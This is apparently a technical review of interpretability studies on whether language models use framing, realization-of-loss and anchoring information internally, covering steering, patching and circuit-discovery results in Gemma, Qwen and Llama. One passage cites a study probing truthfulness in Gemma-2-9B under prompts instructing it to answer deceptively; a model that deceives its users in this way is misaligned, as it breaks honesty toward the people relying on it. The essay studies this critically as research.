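| Held out, asking for a wager or investment choice | 324 | 137 | 81% |
| Written by DeepSeek's model | 28 | 444 | 93% |
| Written by DeepSeek's model, asking for a choice | 12 | 123 | 75% |

The direction works on new prompts, including those from a different writer, although it works on only 9 of the 12 pairs in the last row. The gap is about a third as large when the prompt asks for a decision, which is where the distinction would have to affect behavior. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that directions that separate two classes well also tend to steer well. This suggests that the direction may steer decisions poorly, but the evidence is only correlational.

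It is also unclear what the direction represents. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that it may track a broader distinction between open and closed matters. A pending reimbursement and an unfinished casino visit are both open, but only the casino visit involves a loss that a gambler could try to win back.

### How an apparent link with wagers disappears

Across prompts, a score one standard deviation higher on the direction goes with a wager 84 CHF larger. But when Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject, the size of the amounts, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, the prompt's source and whether it was open or settled, the difference fell to 5 CHF and was no longer significant.

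Suppose the finance prompts score higher along the direction than the casino prompts and also mention larger sums. Scores and wagers will then rise together even if realizing a loss has no effect on the wager. Comparing prompts with the same subject and similar amounts removes this source of correlation.

One of these controls could also hide a real effect, because holding constant whether the outcome is open or settled removes the difference that the experiment is about. Walsh and Barkett avoid this problem by comparing the change in score with the change in wager within each pair. The correlation was 0.07, so the change in score accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the wager change. For the risk rating, the correlation was 0.001.

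Even this comparison could miss a uniform effect. If settling a loss lowered every wager by 50 CHF, however far the score moved, the correlation would be zero. The average difference in wager between the two versions of a prompt would measure the effect more directly.

### What happened when the researchers pushed

Walsh and Barkett then scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it while Gemma answered 648 prompts. Positive strengths push toward "settled" and negative ones toward "open".

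| Strength | Mean change in wager (CHF) | Median change in wager | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | 0 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | 0 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.2 | 0 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | 0 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.8 | 0 | −0.080 |

The mean wager rose slightly at both positive and negative strengths, and the median change was zero at every strength. If the direction worked as the realization effect does in people, positive strengths would have lowered wagers and negative ones would have raised them. The result looks more like a slight disruption than control over risk-taking.

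The risk ratings are a possible exception. They rose with the push toward "open" and fell steadily as the push toward "settled" grew, which matches the human effect. They varied by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals, so the pattern may be noise. It is still a reason not to rule out that the direction influences risk.

### How much the null result can tell us

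Walsh and Barkett argue that the push was not simply too weak, because even a weak push should have had opposite effects when they reversed its sign. This isn't convincing, because noise can easily hide a small effect and they tried only one negative strength. Better evidence comes from their measurements, in which the open and settled versions of a decision prompt differ by an average of 137 along the direction. If the steering strengths are on the same scale, a push of 150 covers that whole difference, but the negative push of 50 covers only about a third of it.

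A bigger concern is that Walsh and Barkett steered only the final token, while the words describing the loss come earlier. If Gemma computes the implications of an open loss at those earlier tokens, steering the last one would not change that computation. Walsh and Barkett suggest repeating the experiment with steering at all token positions and at layers 14 to 22.

They also tested whether steering could change a more direct judgment, by having Gemma label each scenario as realized or paper. Gemma chose "realized" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at a strength of +100 and 12.0% at −100. Both shifts have the expected sign but amount to about 38 and 13 prompts out of 648. Accuracy stayed near 52%, close to chance. If steering can barely change whether Gemma labels a loss as realized, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence about whether Gemma uses the distinction. The check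 is also flawed, because it used a direction built from all the prompts and some prompts contained the instruction twice.

At a strength of −50, 222 of the 648 responses were also unusable because they did not contain exactly two whole numbers as instructed. The failure rate was 49% for prompts written by Claude Sonnet and 21% for those written by GPT-5.4, so the remaining answers may not be typical. Measuring logit gaps instead of wagers would also reveal smaller effects.

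Finally, Gemma showed no clear human-like effect to explain. If changing a prompt from "open" to "settled" doesn't change its wager, then an internal edit that perfectly reproduces that change shouldn't either.

The study therefore shows that adding this direction to the final token at layer 18 doesn't strongly change Gemma's wagers. Whether a loss is settled could still affect them. Walsh and Barkett think the direction records the status of the loss but doesn't influence the number Gemma writes, which may depend more on the instructions, default answers or numbers in the prompt. That is possible, but the experiment could also have found little effect because the direction was added at the wrong layer or token.

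### Why a model can encode something without using it

A model may encode that a loss is settled because this helps it predict the rest of the story, and the residual stream can still carry that information when the model writes a wager. A probe finds the information because a researcher trained it to do so, but the model's later layers have fixed weights that may respond to something else.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the conditions for steering as a product. For a small push v, the change in the total probability of a chosen set of tokens is approximately

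σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σₚ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors set separate conditions:

- Capacity: the push must change the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. In four open models, this sensitivity was concentrated in a median of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions available.
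- Responsiveness: the chosen tokens must be neither very unlikely nor almost certain. If their total probability is q, this factor is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.1 when q is 1%.
- Alignment: the push must favor the chosen tokens over the others in that particular prompt.

In Shafran and Geva's experiments, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Gemma's wagers could have stayed the same for any of these reasons. For instance, if Gemma is almost certain to write "100", modest steering won't make "50" likely. A direction averaged over examples about casinos, budgets and reimbursements could also favor larger wagers in some prompts and smaller ones in others.

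A direction that influences the output can still include parts that have little effect on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on their match to the probe and 1% for random ones.

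When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with figures of 12%, 8.5% and 1%. So the probe is a poor guide to what the model uses, but far from useless. Tiwari and colleagues also cite earlier work that removed the information a probe reads and found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property need not match how much the model's task depends on that property.

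### Moral dilemmas: a frame that the tuned model does use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a study outside economics, compares encoding and use more clearly. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each. They asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified, and measured the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No".

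| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning accounts | 92% | 97% |
| Shift toward "Yes" in the sympathetic account | 0.04 logits | 12.18 logits |

Both versions of the model encode the frame, but only the tuned one changes its verdict with it. To test whether the tuned model uses the information the probe reads, Konrad and colleagues patched the final token's activation at layer 20. Patching the activation from the condemning account into a run on the sympathetic account recovered 89% of the difference in verdicts, and the reverse patch recovered 52%. They excluded 17 dilemmas in which the two accounts produced similar verdicts, because recovery is unstable when the difference is small.

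They then averaged out the output of ten attention heads, which cut the shift from 12.18 logits to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4. At layer 25, they removed a four-dimensional part of the activation that carried the frame, after excluding the direction that directly separates "Yes" from "No". The shift fell by 82%, compared with at most 5% when they removed random four-dimensional parts. These results are much better evidence of causal use than a probe's accuracy.

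The most useful result for interpreting Walsh and Barkett comes from an earlier version of the study, *Shingeki no Features*. On 40 of these dilemmas, steering Gemma 3 4B along the mean difference between frames recovered less than 5% of the gap in verdicts. Steering along a single direction can therefore fail in the same model where patching the whole activation works. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) similarly reports that steering along a direction had a measurable but insufficient effect, even at a place that patching had shown to matter. Walsh and Barkett might therefore have gotten a null result even if Gemma did use the distinction.

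The moral accounts sometimes contain different facts, so they are not strictly frames. In one *Game of Thrones* example, the sympathetic account describes a servant who holds a door to save a girl, while the condemning one describes the family that used him and left him to die. A question about whether "these actions" are justified could refer to the servant's conduct in the first account and the family's in the second. Konrad and colleagues found a shift of 10.78 logits in ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, but those controls don't guarantee that the facts match.

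The evidence that the base model doesn't use the frame is also less direct. The confidence interval for its average shift is so narrow that the shift for an individual dilemma must typically be less than one logit. The base model may just not treat the final question as one to answer with "Yes" or "No". Testing it on obviously justified and unjustified actions would show whether its verdict responds to the story at all.

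If it does respond, the comparison would support a version of the trained-norm explanation in which pretraining teaches the model to recognize a frame and post-training connects that frame to a judgment. Consistent with this, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that a moral signal used by 13 open models can be recovered from their base versions, and that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) reshapes it. But economic frames may not follow the same pattern, since risk framing depended mostly on the base model in Itzhak and colleagues' swap experiment.

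### A test of whether the model uses the frame

An experiment on paper and realized losses could combine the two studies. The model would accept or decline one fixed bet, so researchers could measure the logit gap between the two answers instead of the size of a wager.

1. Measure the effect of the wording. The logit gap should differ between a paper loss and a realized loss of the same size, across several wordings. If it doesn't, there is no framing effect to trace.
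2. Insert the frame. The researchers copy activations from the realized-loss run into the paper-loss run, both at the final token and where the two descriptions differ, and check whether the gap moves toward its realized-loss value. They then narrow the patch to a few directions found in other scenarios. Copying a frame's state into a neutral prompt has changed choices in other experiments, so this can work.
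3. Remove the frame. In both runs, they replace the activation along those directions with its average over the two versions. The framing effect should shrink if the ordinary choice depends on them.
4. Check that the edit is specific. It should change the answer to "Can this loss still be won back?" but not the choice in a placebo task. An equally large edit for an irrelevant contrast, such as shops being open or closed, should have much less effect on the bet.

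Passing all four tests would show that the model uses the distinction, but not that it keeps anything like a mental account. To test for a mental account, researchers could vary the bet. Merkle and colleagues found the human effect only for bets with a small chance of a large win. If the edited state works like an open account, making a loss "open" should increase the appeal of a long shot more than the appeal of an even-odds bet. If the edit instead triggers a general association between "open" and "keep playing", it should make both bets more appealing.

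## Anchoring: how an irrelevant number reaches the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate toward a number seen earlier, even an arbitrary one. A model might have a reason to distinguish settled losses from unsettled ones, since the difference could matter to a sensible gambler, but it has no such reason to use an arbitrary number. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports median guesses of 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

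Anchoring is a good test of the word-association explanation because the number on a wheel carries no information about the question. If it still changes a model's answer, the text has had an effect without giving any reason for one. Two other explanations are easier to rule out, since norms such as fairness don't apply to a question about UN membership and a random number doesn't suggest a particular kind of person. It is harder to rule out that the model is recalling the experiment, which is famous.

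The classic wording weakens the test, though. People first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and a reader might take that question as a hint that the number is plausible. An early study of models, *CBEval* (2024), has the same problem. The token "750" received the second-highest Shapley value, but it appeared in the sentence "Your friend guesses 750", and a friend's guess is evidence about the answer.

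### A slot machine and nine possible answers

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the effect of irrelevant numbers inside four models. They took 100 estimation questions from a public collection of anchoring studies and gave each nine answer options, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine preceded the question and contained one of the anchors. In the matched control, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaced the anchor.

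The models answered with a letter, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options. They measured behavior by the expected answer, which weights each option's value by its probability. To trace the effect, they needed a measure based on logits:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

In an invented example, the control prompt gives 27 days a logit of 4.0 and 49 days a logit of 1.0, so m is 3.0. With 49 on the slot machine, the logits become 3.5 and 2.5, and m falls to 1.0. The correct answer is still more likely than the anchor, but the odds in its favor have dropped from about 20:1 to less than 3:1.

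Each cell in this table gives the low-anchor figure, then the high-anchor figure. The shift in the expected answer is expressed as a fraction of the range of the options.

| Model | Shift in expected answer | Mean change in m | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.112, +0.134 | −1.28, −2.29 | 0.47, 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −0.141, +0.202 | −3.69, −7.10 | 0.29, 0.60 |
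| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.035, +0.042 | −0.12, −0.31 | 0.33, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −0.063, +0.023 | −0.78, −1.41 | 0.34, 0.18 |

Every model's answers moved toward the anchor on average. If the options in the example run from 15 to 49 days, the largest shift is about 7 days and the smallest is less than one. The base models show the effect too, so post-training didn't create it.

Half of the correlations, which compare how the 100 questions rank on the two measures, are below 0.35. For tuned Llama with high anchors, the correlation is only 0.18, so a large change in m hardly predicts a large change in behavior. The two can easily differ. For example, if the number 49 makes a model favor 45, the expected answer rises but m may stay the same. If it shifts the model's answer from 27 to 15, m falls even though the answer has moved away from the anchor. A circuit for m is therefore only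 partly a circuit for anchoring, especially in tuned Llama with high anchors.

Changes in m are also hard to compare between base and tuned models. After tuning, the high anchor changed Llama's m more than four times as much as before, but the shift in its expected answer fell by almost half. This may be because tuned models have larger logit gaps overall.

Another difficulty is that the anchor appears twice in the prompt, on the slot machine and among the options, so a model could favor the option that repeats an earlier number without changing its estimate. Results with shorter lists count against this as the whole explanation, because simple matching should work at least as well with two options as with nine. Tuned Qwen showed the expected shift in both directions on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options that spanned the low and high anchors. With two options,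 it moved away from the number on the slot machine. A direct test would leave the anchor off the list and check whether the model still moves toward nearby values.

### Scoring components and connections

Each component's input from the residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so researchers can change one output in that sum and leave the rest alone. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and whose edges connect the output of one node to the input of a later one. Even the small GPT-2 model has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so patching each one separately is slow.

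Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch with a gradient:

score(u → v) = [z_u(anchored) − z_u(control)] · ∇ᵥm

Here z_u is the output of node u, and ∇ᵥm is how fast m changes with the input of node v. Node attribution patching instead uses the gradient at u's output, which combines the effects of all the connections leaving u.

Suppose the slot-machine number changes one head's output by 2 units, and two later components receive that output. Through one component, m falls by 0.5 for each unit of change, and through the other it rises by 0.5. The edge scores are −1 and +1, so both connections look important, but the node score is their sum, zero, so the head looks irrelevant.

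Gradients also give poor estimates where a component's response is flat, which is why attribution patching missed the earlier unit whose input went from −1 to 2. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two states. That unit's gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate becomes 3 × 2/3 = 2, the true change. Hanna and colleagues found that five points along the path were enough.

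These corrections matter because the uncorrected estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared edge scores with the effects of real patches and found that the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and tended to overstate them.

### How much of the effect the circuits recover

To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in m that the circuit preserves:

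f = [m(circuit) − m(anchored)] / [m(control) − m(anchored)]

In the invented example, m is 3.0 in the control run and 1.0 in the anchored run. If m is 2.6 when only the circuit keeps its control values, f is (2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 80%.

Owusu and colleagues calculated f for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the nodes or edges, then took the area under the curve. This area is the circuit performance ratio, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed in *MIB* for comparing methods without choosing one circuit size.

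| What gets a score | Gradient | Recovery score across models and anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | At one point | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Nodes | Averaged along the path | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Edges | At one point | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Edges | Averaged along the path | 0.92 to 0.97 |

Random sets of edges scored 0.25 to 0.33. A score of 0.25 is effectively the minimum, because the largest circuit short of the full model has half the edges, and a ranking that recovers nothing up to that point is still credited with the area under a straight line from there to full recovery. The weakest node result, 0.36, is therefore close to no recovery.

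A high score doesn't mean that the circuit is small either, since sizes below 5% make up only a twentieth of the area. For tuned Llama with low anchors, the best method scored 0.92 overall, but a circuit with 5% of the edges recovered only 41% of the effect. Each attention head has three separate inputs, and counting the connections into all of them gives about 0.9 million edges for Qwen and 1.6 million for Llama. Even a 5% circuit can have up to 47,000 edges in Qwen or 80,000 in Llama, too many to interpret one by one.

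The advantage of edges over nodes suggests that no small set of "anchoring heads" accounts for the effect. A head that picks up the slot-machine number may pass it to many later components, only some of which affect the answer, and may do other work as well. Keeping or replacing the whole head affects all of these functions at once. But edges allow a finer selection whatever the task, and Owusu and colleagues note that earlier work found the same advantage on other tasks.

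Feed-forward networks are overrepresented in the circuits. In base Qwen, connections from feed-forward networks to attention heads make up 3.4% of all edges but about 20% of the top 5%. These networks could be converting the anchor into something that affects the estimate. However, each network is one large node, whereas attention is split into many small ones, so the networks' connections may rank highly because they carry larger changes.

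### Low and high anchors, before and after tuning

When each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges, the low- and high-anchor circuits in the same model share 66% to 71% of their edges, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Scores summed by layer have correlations above 0.99 between the two anchors. A circuit found with one anchor also works for the other, with recovery scores of 0.93 to 0.98.

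This is good evidence that both anchors act mostly through the same connections. It doesn't show what those connections carry, partly because the control replaces the number with a row of X's instead of another number. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of comparison prompt largely defines the task that a circuit explains. Both comparisons here contrast a number with a row of X's, so some of the shared connections may only register that a number is present. Comparing the low-anchor prompt directly with the high-anchor prompt would remove that difference.

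Base and tuned models share nearly as many edges, 64% to 66%, but their small circuits transfer less reliably. The table shows how much of the low-anchor effect each model recovers with 5% of its edges, depending on where the ranking of edges came from. A value of 1 is full recovery. The counterpart is the same model's other version, base or tuned.

| Model tested on low anchors | Own low-anchor ranking | Own high-anchor ranking | Counterpart's low-anchor ranking | Counterpart's high-anchor ranking |
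|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 | 1.04 |
| Llama, base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Owusu and colleagues emphasize results such as the fall from 0.92 to 0.29 in base Qwen. They conclude that tuning preserves the broad pathway but changes which edges matter most. Nearly two thirds of the edges in those two circuits are the same, so the results also support Hanna and colleagues' conclusion that measuring the overlap between circuits can't replace testing them.

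But the last column suggests that some of the poor transfer could come from noise rather than tuning. In all four models, the counterpart's high-anchor ranking came closer to full recovery than its low-anchor ranking, even though the high-anchor ranking differs from the test in both anchor and training. Low-anchor rankings may be noisier because low anchors change m only about half as much as high ones.

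Other work makes this more plausible. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the same edge method finds significantly different circuits when researchers resample the data from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 small varied between inputs even with exact patches, so better gradients can't remove all the instability. Finding a circuit on each half of the 100 questions, using the same model, would show how much overlap to expect without any tuning. If that overlap were also about 65%, the overlap between the base and tuned models would not be evidence that tuning had rearranged the circuit.

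A value of 1.74 is well above 1, which means that the circuit overshoots the control answer because it has left out connections that normally pull the other way. Owusu and colleagues cap each value at 1 before calculating the area, which hides the overshoot. Uncapped scores can be even harder to interpret. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a newer method that tops the leaderboard of Mueller and colleagues with an average of 5.6, although exact agreement with the model at every size would score 1. Mueller and colleagues also define a circuit-model distance, which penalizes both overshooting and undershooting. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that this distance may be the better measure for explaining a whole behavior, including an undesirable one, which is the aim here with anchoring.

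### Crediting the words of the prompt

Attribution to prompt words is easier, since it requires only the probabilities of the answers. Valencia-Clavijo used it to study anchoring in six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% for questions about UN membership, and divided each prompt into four fields: the scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor.

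To credit the anchor, he used the Banzhaf value, which averages the effect of adding it to each of the eight possible combinations of the other fields:

β = (1/8) Σ [log P(answer | fields plus anchor) − log P(answer | fields)]

A Shapley value averages the same eight differences but gives a quarter of the weight to adding the anchor to an empty prompt and another quarter to adding it last. The Banzhaf value weights all eight differences equally.

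Higher anchors generally raised the models' expected answers. The typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people. The effect mostly persisted with other questions and pairs of numbers, which makes it less likely that the models were repeating the published result. But the prompts still asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, so the anchor could have served as a hint.

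Credit and behavior often didn't match. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after a higher anchor, yet the anchor's average credit usually fell. Valencia-Clavijo treats these as different aspects of a model's sensitivity, but the mismatch may arise because he averages β over all 101 answers. If an anchor raises the log-probability of "65%" by 1 and lowers that of "10%" by 1, the mean change is zero even though the estimate rises. If the anchor makes every percentage more likely by the same factor, the mean rises but the estimate doesn't change. Crediting the anchor for the difference between the log-probabilities of a high and a low answer would avoid both problems.

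Mohammadi's word-level method measures a difference of this kind, the log-odds of answer A over answer B. One version compares small edits to a prompt with a real price change. For the flight question, raising the cheaper fare by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing that flight by 3.25. After ten edits to wording and layout, the same increase lowered them by only 2.50. Across 16 flight questions, the method gave more credit to the ten edits together than to the price change on half the questions for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the two Gemma models, it gave more credit to the price change on three quarters of the questions.

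But when one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models gave it a probability above 0.9. Irrelevant text can therefore shift the log-odds considerably without changing a clear choice. Anchoring seems to depend on confidence in a similar way. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confident but wrong, and were susceptible when accurate but unsure.

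Owusu and colleagues use two prompts that differ only in the number. Any difference inside the model must therefore start at the number, so they don't need to estimate how much each word contributed.

### Does anchoring happen in early layers?

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, also looked inside a model and concluded that anchoring is shallow. They first tested eleven models on 60 questions that asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, and 40 that included an unrelated number, such as the number of socks in a drawer. GPT-4o met their criteria for anchoring on 37% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 13% of those with unrelated numbers. This fits the idea that a higher-or-lower question works partly as a hint. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because for unrelated numbers the researchers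 counted any large, statistically significant change, even one away from the number.

They then traced how the tuned Llama-3.1-8B processed ten questions. They disrupted the answer by adding noise to the embeddings of selected words, then restored the original activation at one layer and token at a time. Restoring it at the anchor, "higher" or "lower" helped recover the answer only before the middle layers, and generally no more than restoring it at the subject of the question.

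The finding shows up to which layer the activation at the anchor's position matters. Attention can copy the number to later positions, after which restoring the activation at the original position does little, even if later layers still use the copy. Information from almost any word early in a prompt could be copied this way. The noise also covered the subject of the question, so the results partly reflect how the model answers the question, not just how the anchor affects the answer.

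Owusu and colleagues' edges can start at any position, so their measure of depth is more informative. In both Llama models, scores were highest in earlier layers and dropped sharply after the middle, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. In both Qwen models, scores were spread over the middle and later layers. The agreement between the two studies comes from the same Llama model, so early processing may be a property of Llama rather than of anchoring. *CogBias* gives some broader support for early layers, since a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring needed strong steering in those layers. But its steering vectors came from instructions to trust or distrust mental shortcuts, which may act at a different depth from a number on a slot machine.

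### Whether the same circuit could carry a gain or loss frame

Anchoring matters most directly in experiments where a model answers with a number. Its offer in the dictator game could shift toward the size of the pot, or its casino wager toward the size of an earlier loss, just as an estimate shifts toward the number on a slot machine. Researchers could measure this by adding an irrelevant number to those prompts. If a model offered less in the dictator game after reading that a slot machine had stopped on 10, part of its apparent generosity would depend on nearby numbers.

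The link to the $50 and $100 prompts is weaker because a model could ignore the slot machine but has to process the words "receiving" and "losing" to understand the choice. A frame may also act through fewer components than an anchor. In the study of moral dilemmas, averaging out ten attention heads removed more than half of a frame's effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits even for the same task, so a circuit found with slot-machine prompts may not apply to other kinds of anchor, let alone to gains and losses.

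Researchers could test the connection with a pair of prompts that differ in one word. In both, someone who has $100 chooses between a gamble and a sure option, which one prompt describes as "keep $50" and the other as "lose $50". Either way, the sure option leaves the person with $50, and if each verb is a single token, the prompts line up as exactly as Owusu and colleagues' controls. Researchers would then measure how much of the difference between the two prompts' logit gaps the anchoring circuit recovers.

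The anchoring circuit is best compared with a circuit for an unrelated multiple-choice task, such as the questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark that state the color of a box and then ask for it. Random edges would be too easy a comparison, because any circuit for a multiple-choice question includes the connections that turn a preference into a letter. If the anchoring circuit did no better than the box circuit, anchors and frames would have little in common beyond the answer format. If it did much better, that would suggest a frame acts partly through the same connections as an irrelevant number, as the word-association explanation predicts.

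## Copying a frame's internal state into a neutral prompt

If a frame changes a model's choices through an internal state, then inducing that state during a neutral prompt should produce the same choices as the frame. Researchers test this by subtracting the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a framed one, then adding the difference to its activations as it processes the neutral prompt.

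As with any patching experiment, a copied state that reproduces only part of the framing effect may still help cause it. A state that reproduces the full effect may do so because it already contains the model's decision, or because copying it disrupts the model in a way that an unrelated state of the same size would too.

### Pain and pleasure in a points game

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They told it to maximize points. In some prompts they added that choosing 3 brings a moment of pain, and in others that choosing 2 brings pleasure. They gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild". These additions change the outcomes, so they aren't frames, but the same methods work for both.

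When the prompt mentioned no feelings, Gemma chose 3 every time. When the prompt said 3 would bring pain, Gemma almost never chose it, however mild the pain. When the prompt said 2 would bring pleasure, Gemma chose 2 98% of the time if the pleasure was rated with a number, but only 0.25% of the time if it was described in words. Perhaps the model treated the rating as extra points.

A linear probe perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the first two layers. Probes for intensity explained up to 81% of the variation for pain and 87% for pleasure, with the best results in attention outputs. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, so these figures may not hold for new ones.

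They also tried to predict pain or pleasure from word counts alone, and scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is oddly low, because every prompt in the comparison contains either "pain" or "pleasure", so a working word counter should score 1. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain more information than the words.

To test whether the model uses this information, they took the mean difference in activations between pleasure and pain prompts, scaled it to length 1, and added multiples of it at the final token. Without steering, the logit of "2" was 1.25 higher than the logit of "3". The table shows how much steering with a strength of 200 in each direction changed this gap.

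| Layer | Push toward pleasure | Push toward pain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −1.50 |
| 11 | +0.81 | −1.31 |
| 12 | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| 13 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| 14 | +1.19 | −1.03 |
| 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |

At layer 15, these pushes raised the chance of choosing 2 over 3 from 78% to 90% or lowered it to 42%. At layer 13, both effects had the opposite sign. Steering had its largest effect at the attention output of layer 14, where it changed the gap by up to +2.00 and −2.19. For comparison, a direction built to directly raise "2" over "3" changed the gap by about +50 and −59 at layer 15.

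Small pushes had no visible effect, and Bianco and Shiller conclude that the direction matters mainly at large strengths. Rounding could also explain the lack of visible effect. Nearly all the reported gaps are multiples of 0.0625, as we'd expect from low-precision arithmetic. If the response were linear, a push of 2 at layer 15 would move the gap by only about 0.01, which is too small to show up after rounding.

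Rounding also makes the patching results hard to interpret. Replacing the final token's state at layer 15 with the average state for pain or for pleasure changed nothing, and removing the direction lowered the gap by 0.125. At layer 14, swapping all the attention heads between the two averages produced a difference of 0.188, while swapping single heads produced 0.063 or nothing. Bianco and Shiller suggest that many heads share the effect. But we might also see differences of one to three rounding steps if this site contributed very little.

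The effects may be so weak because of the direction chosen. Attaching pain to 3 or pleasure to 2 favors choosing 2, and with numerical ratings, either one made Gemma choose 2 almost every time. There is no obvious reason why a direction that separates these two conditions would control the choice. The direction may also encode which number the added clause mentions, in which case pushing toward pleasure would favor "2" by word association.

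An experiment that follows the test's logic more closely would use the difference in Gemma's internal state between a pain prompt, where it chooses 2, and the prompt without feelings, where it chooses 3. Adding that difference to its internal state on the prompt without feelings should make it choose 2. Testing later layers would also help, because Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of 42, and the model can attend to the prompt again in the other 26.

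### Finding the right answer or ruling out the wrong ones

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped a model's internal states between two instructions for the same multiple-choice question. One instruction is to reason step by step and pick the correct options, and the other is to pick the wrong ones. Both lead to the same answer if followed properly, but models often answer differently.

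The researchers added a new, untrained token to the end of each prompt and swapped only the state at that token. The token has no meaning of its own, so its state comes mostly from the earlier text, through attention. They also padded the shorter instruction so that the token had the same position in both prompts. Adding the token without swapping anything changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

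They chose the layers where the states for the two instructions differed most clearly, which were 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. At each of these layers, they replaced the token's state with the one from the other prompt, then let the model write its answer. The last column below gives the share of answers in which the model ruled out more or fewer wrong options after the replacement.

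| Model and questions | Accuracy when finding the right option | Accuracy when eliminating wrong ones | Answers with a changed number of eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 14% |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 21% |
| GLM, general | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 17% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 27% |

The swap clearly affects answers, but it doesn't make one instruction behave like the other. If it did, each accuracy should move toward that of the prompt that supplied the state, but both rose in all four rows. For example, Qwen's accuracy at finding the right medical answer rose to 80.3% after the model received a state from a prompt that scored 74.4%.

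The transferred state may be adding a second answer, because it comes from a run on the same question and can contain a tentative answer as well as the instruction. Gao and colleagues argue against a simple pooling effect, because combining the answers from swapped runs beat combining the answers from ordinary runs on the medical questions, by 1.4 points for Qwen and 0.6 for GLM. But the swapped runs may themselves pool information from both prompts.

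Their scoring could also contribute to the gains. They ran two wordings of each instruction and counted a question as correct only if both gave the right answer, so a swap that made the two wordings give the same answer more often would raise the score.

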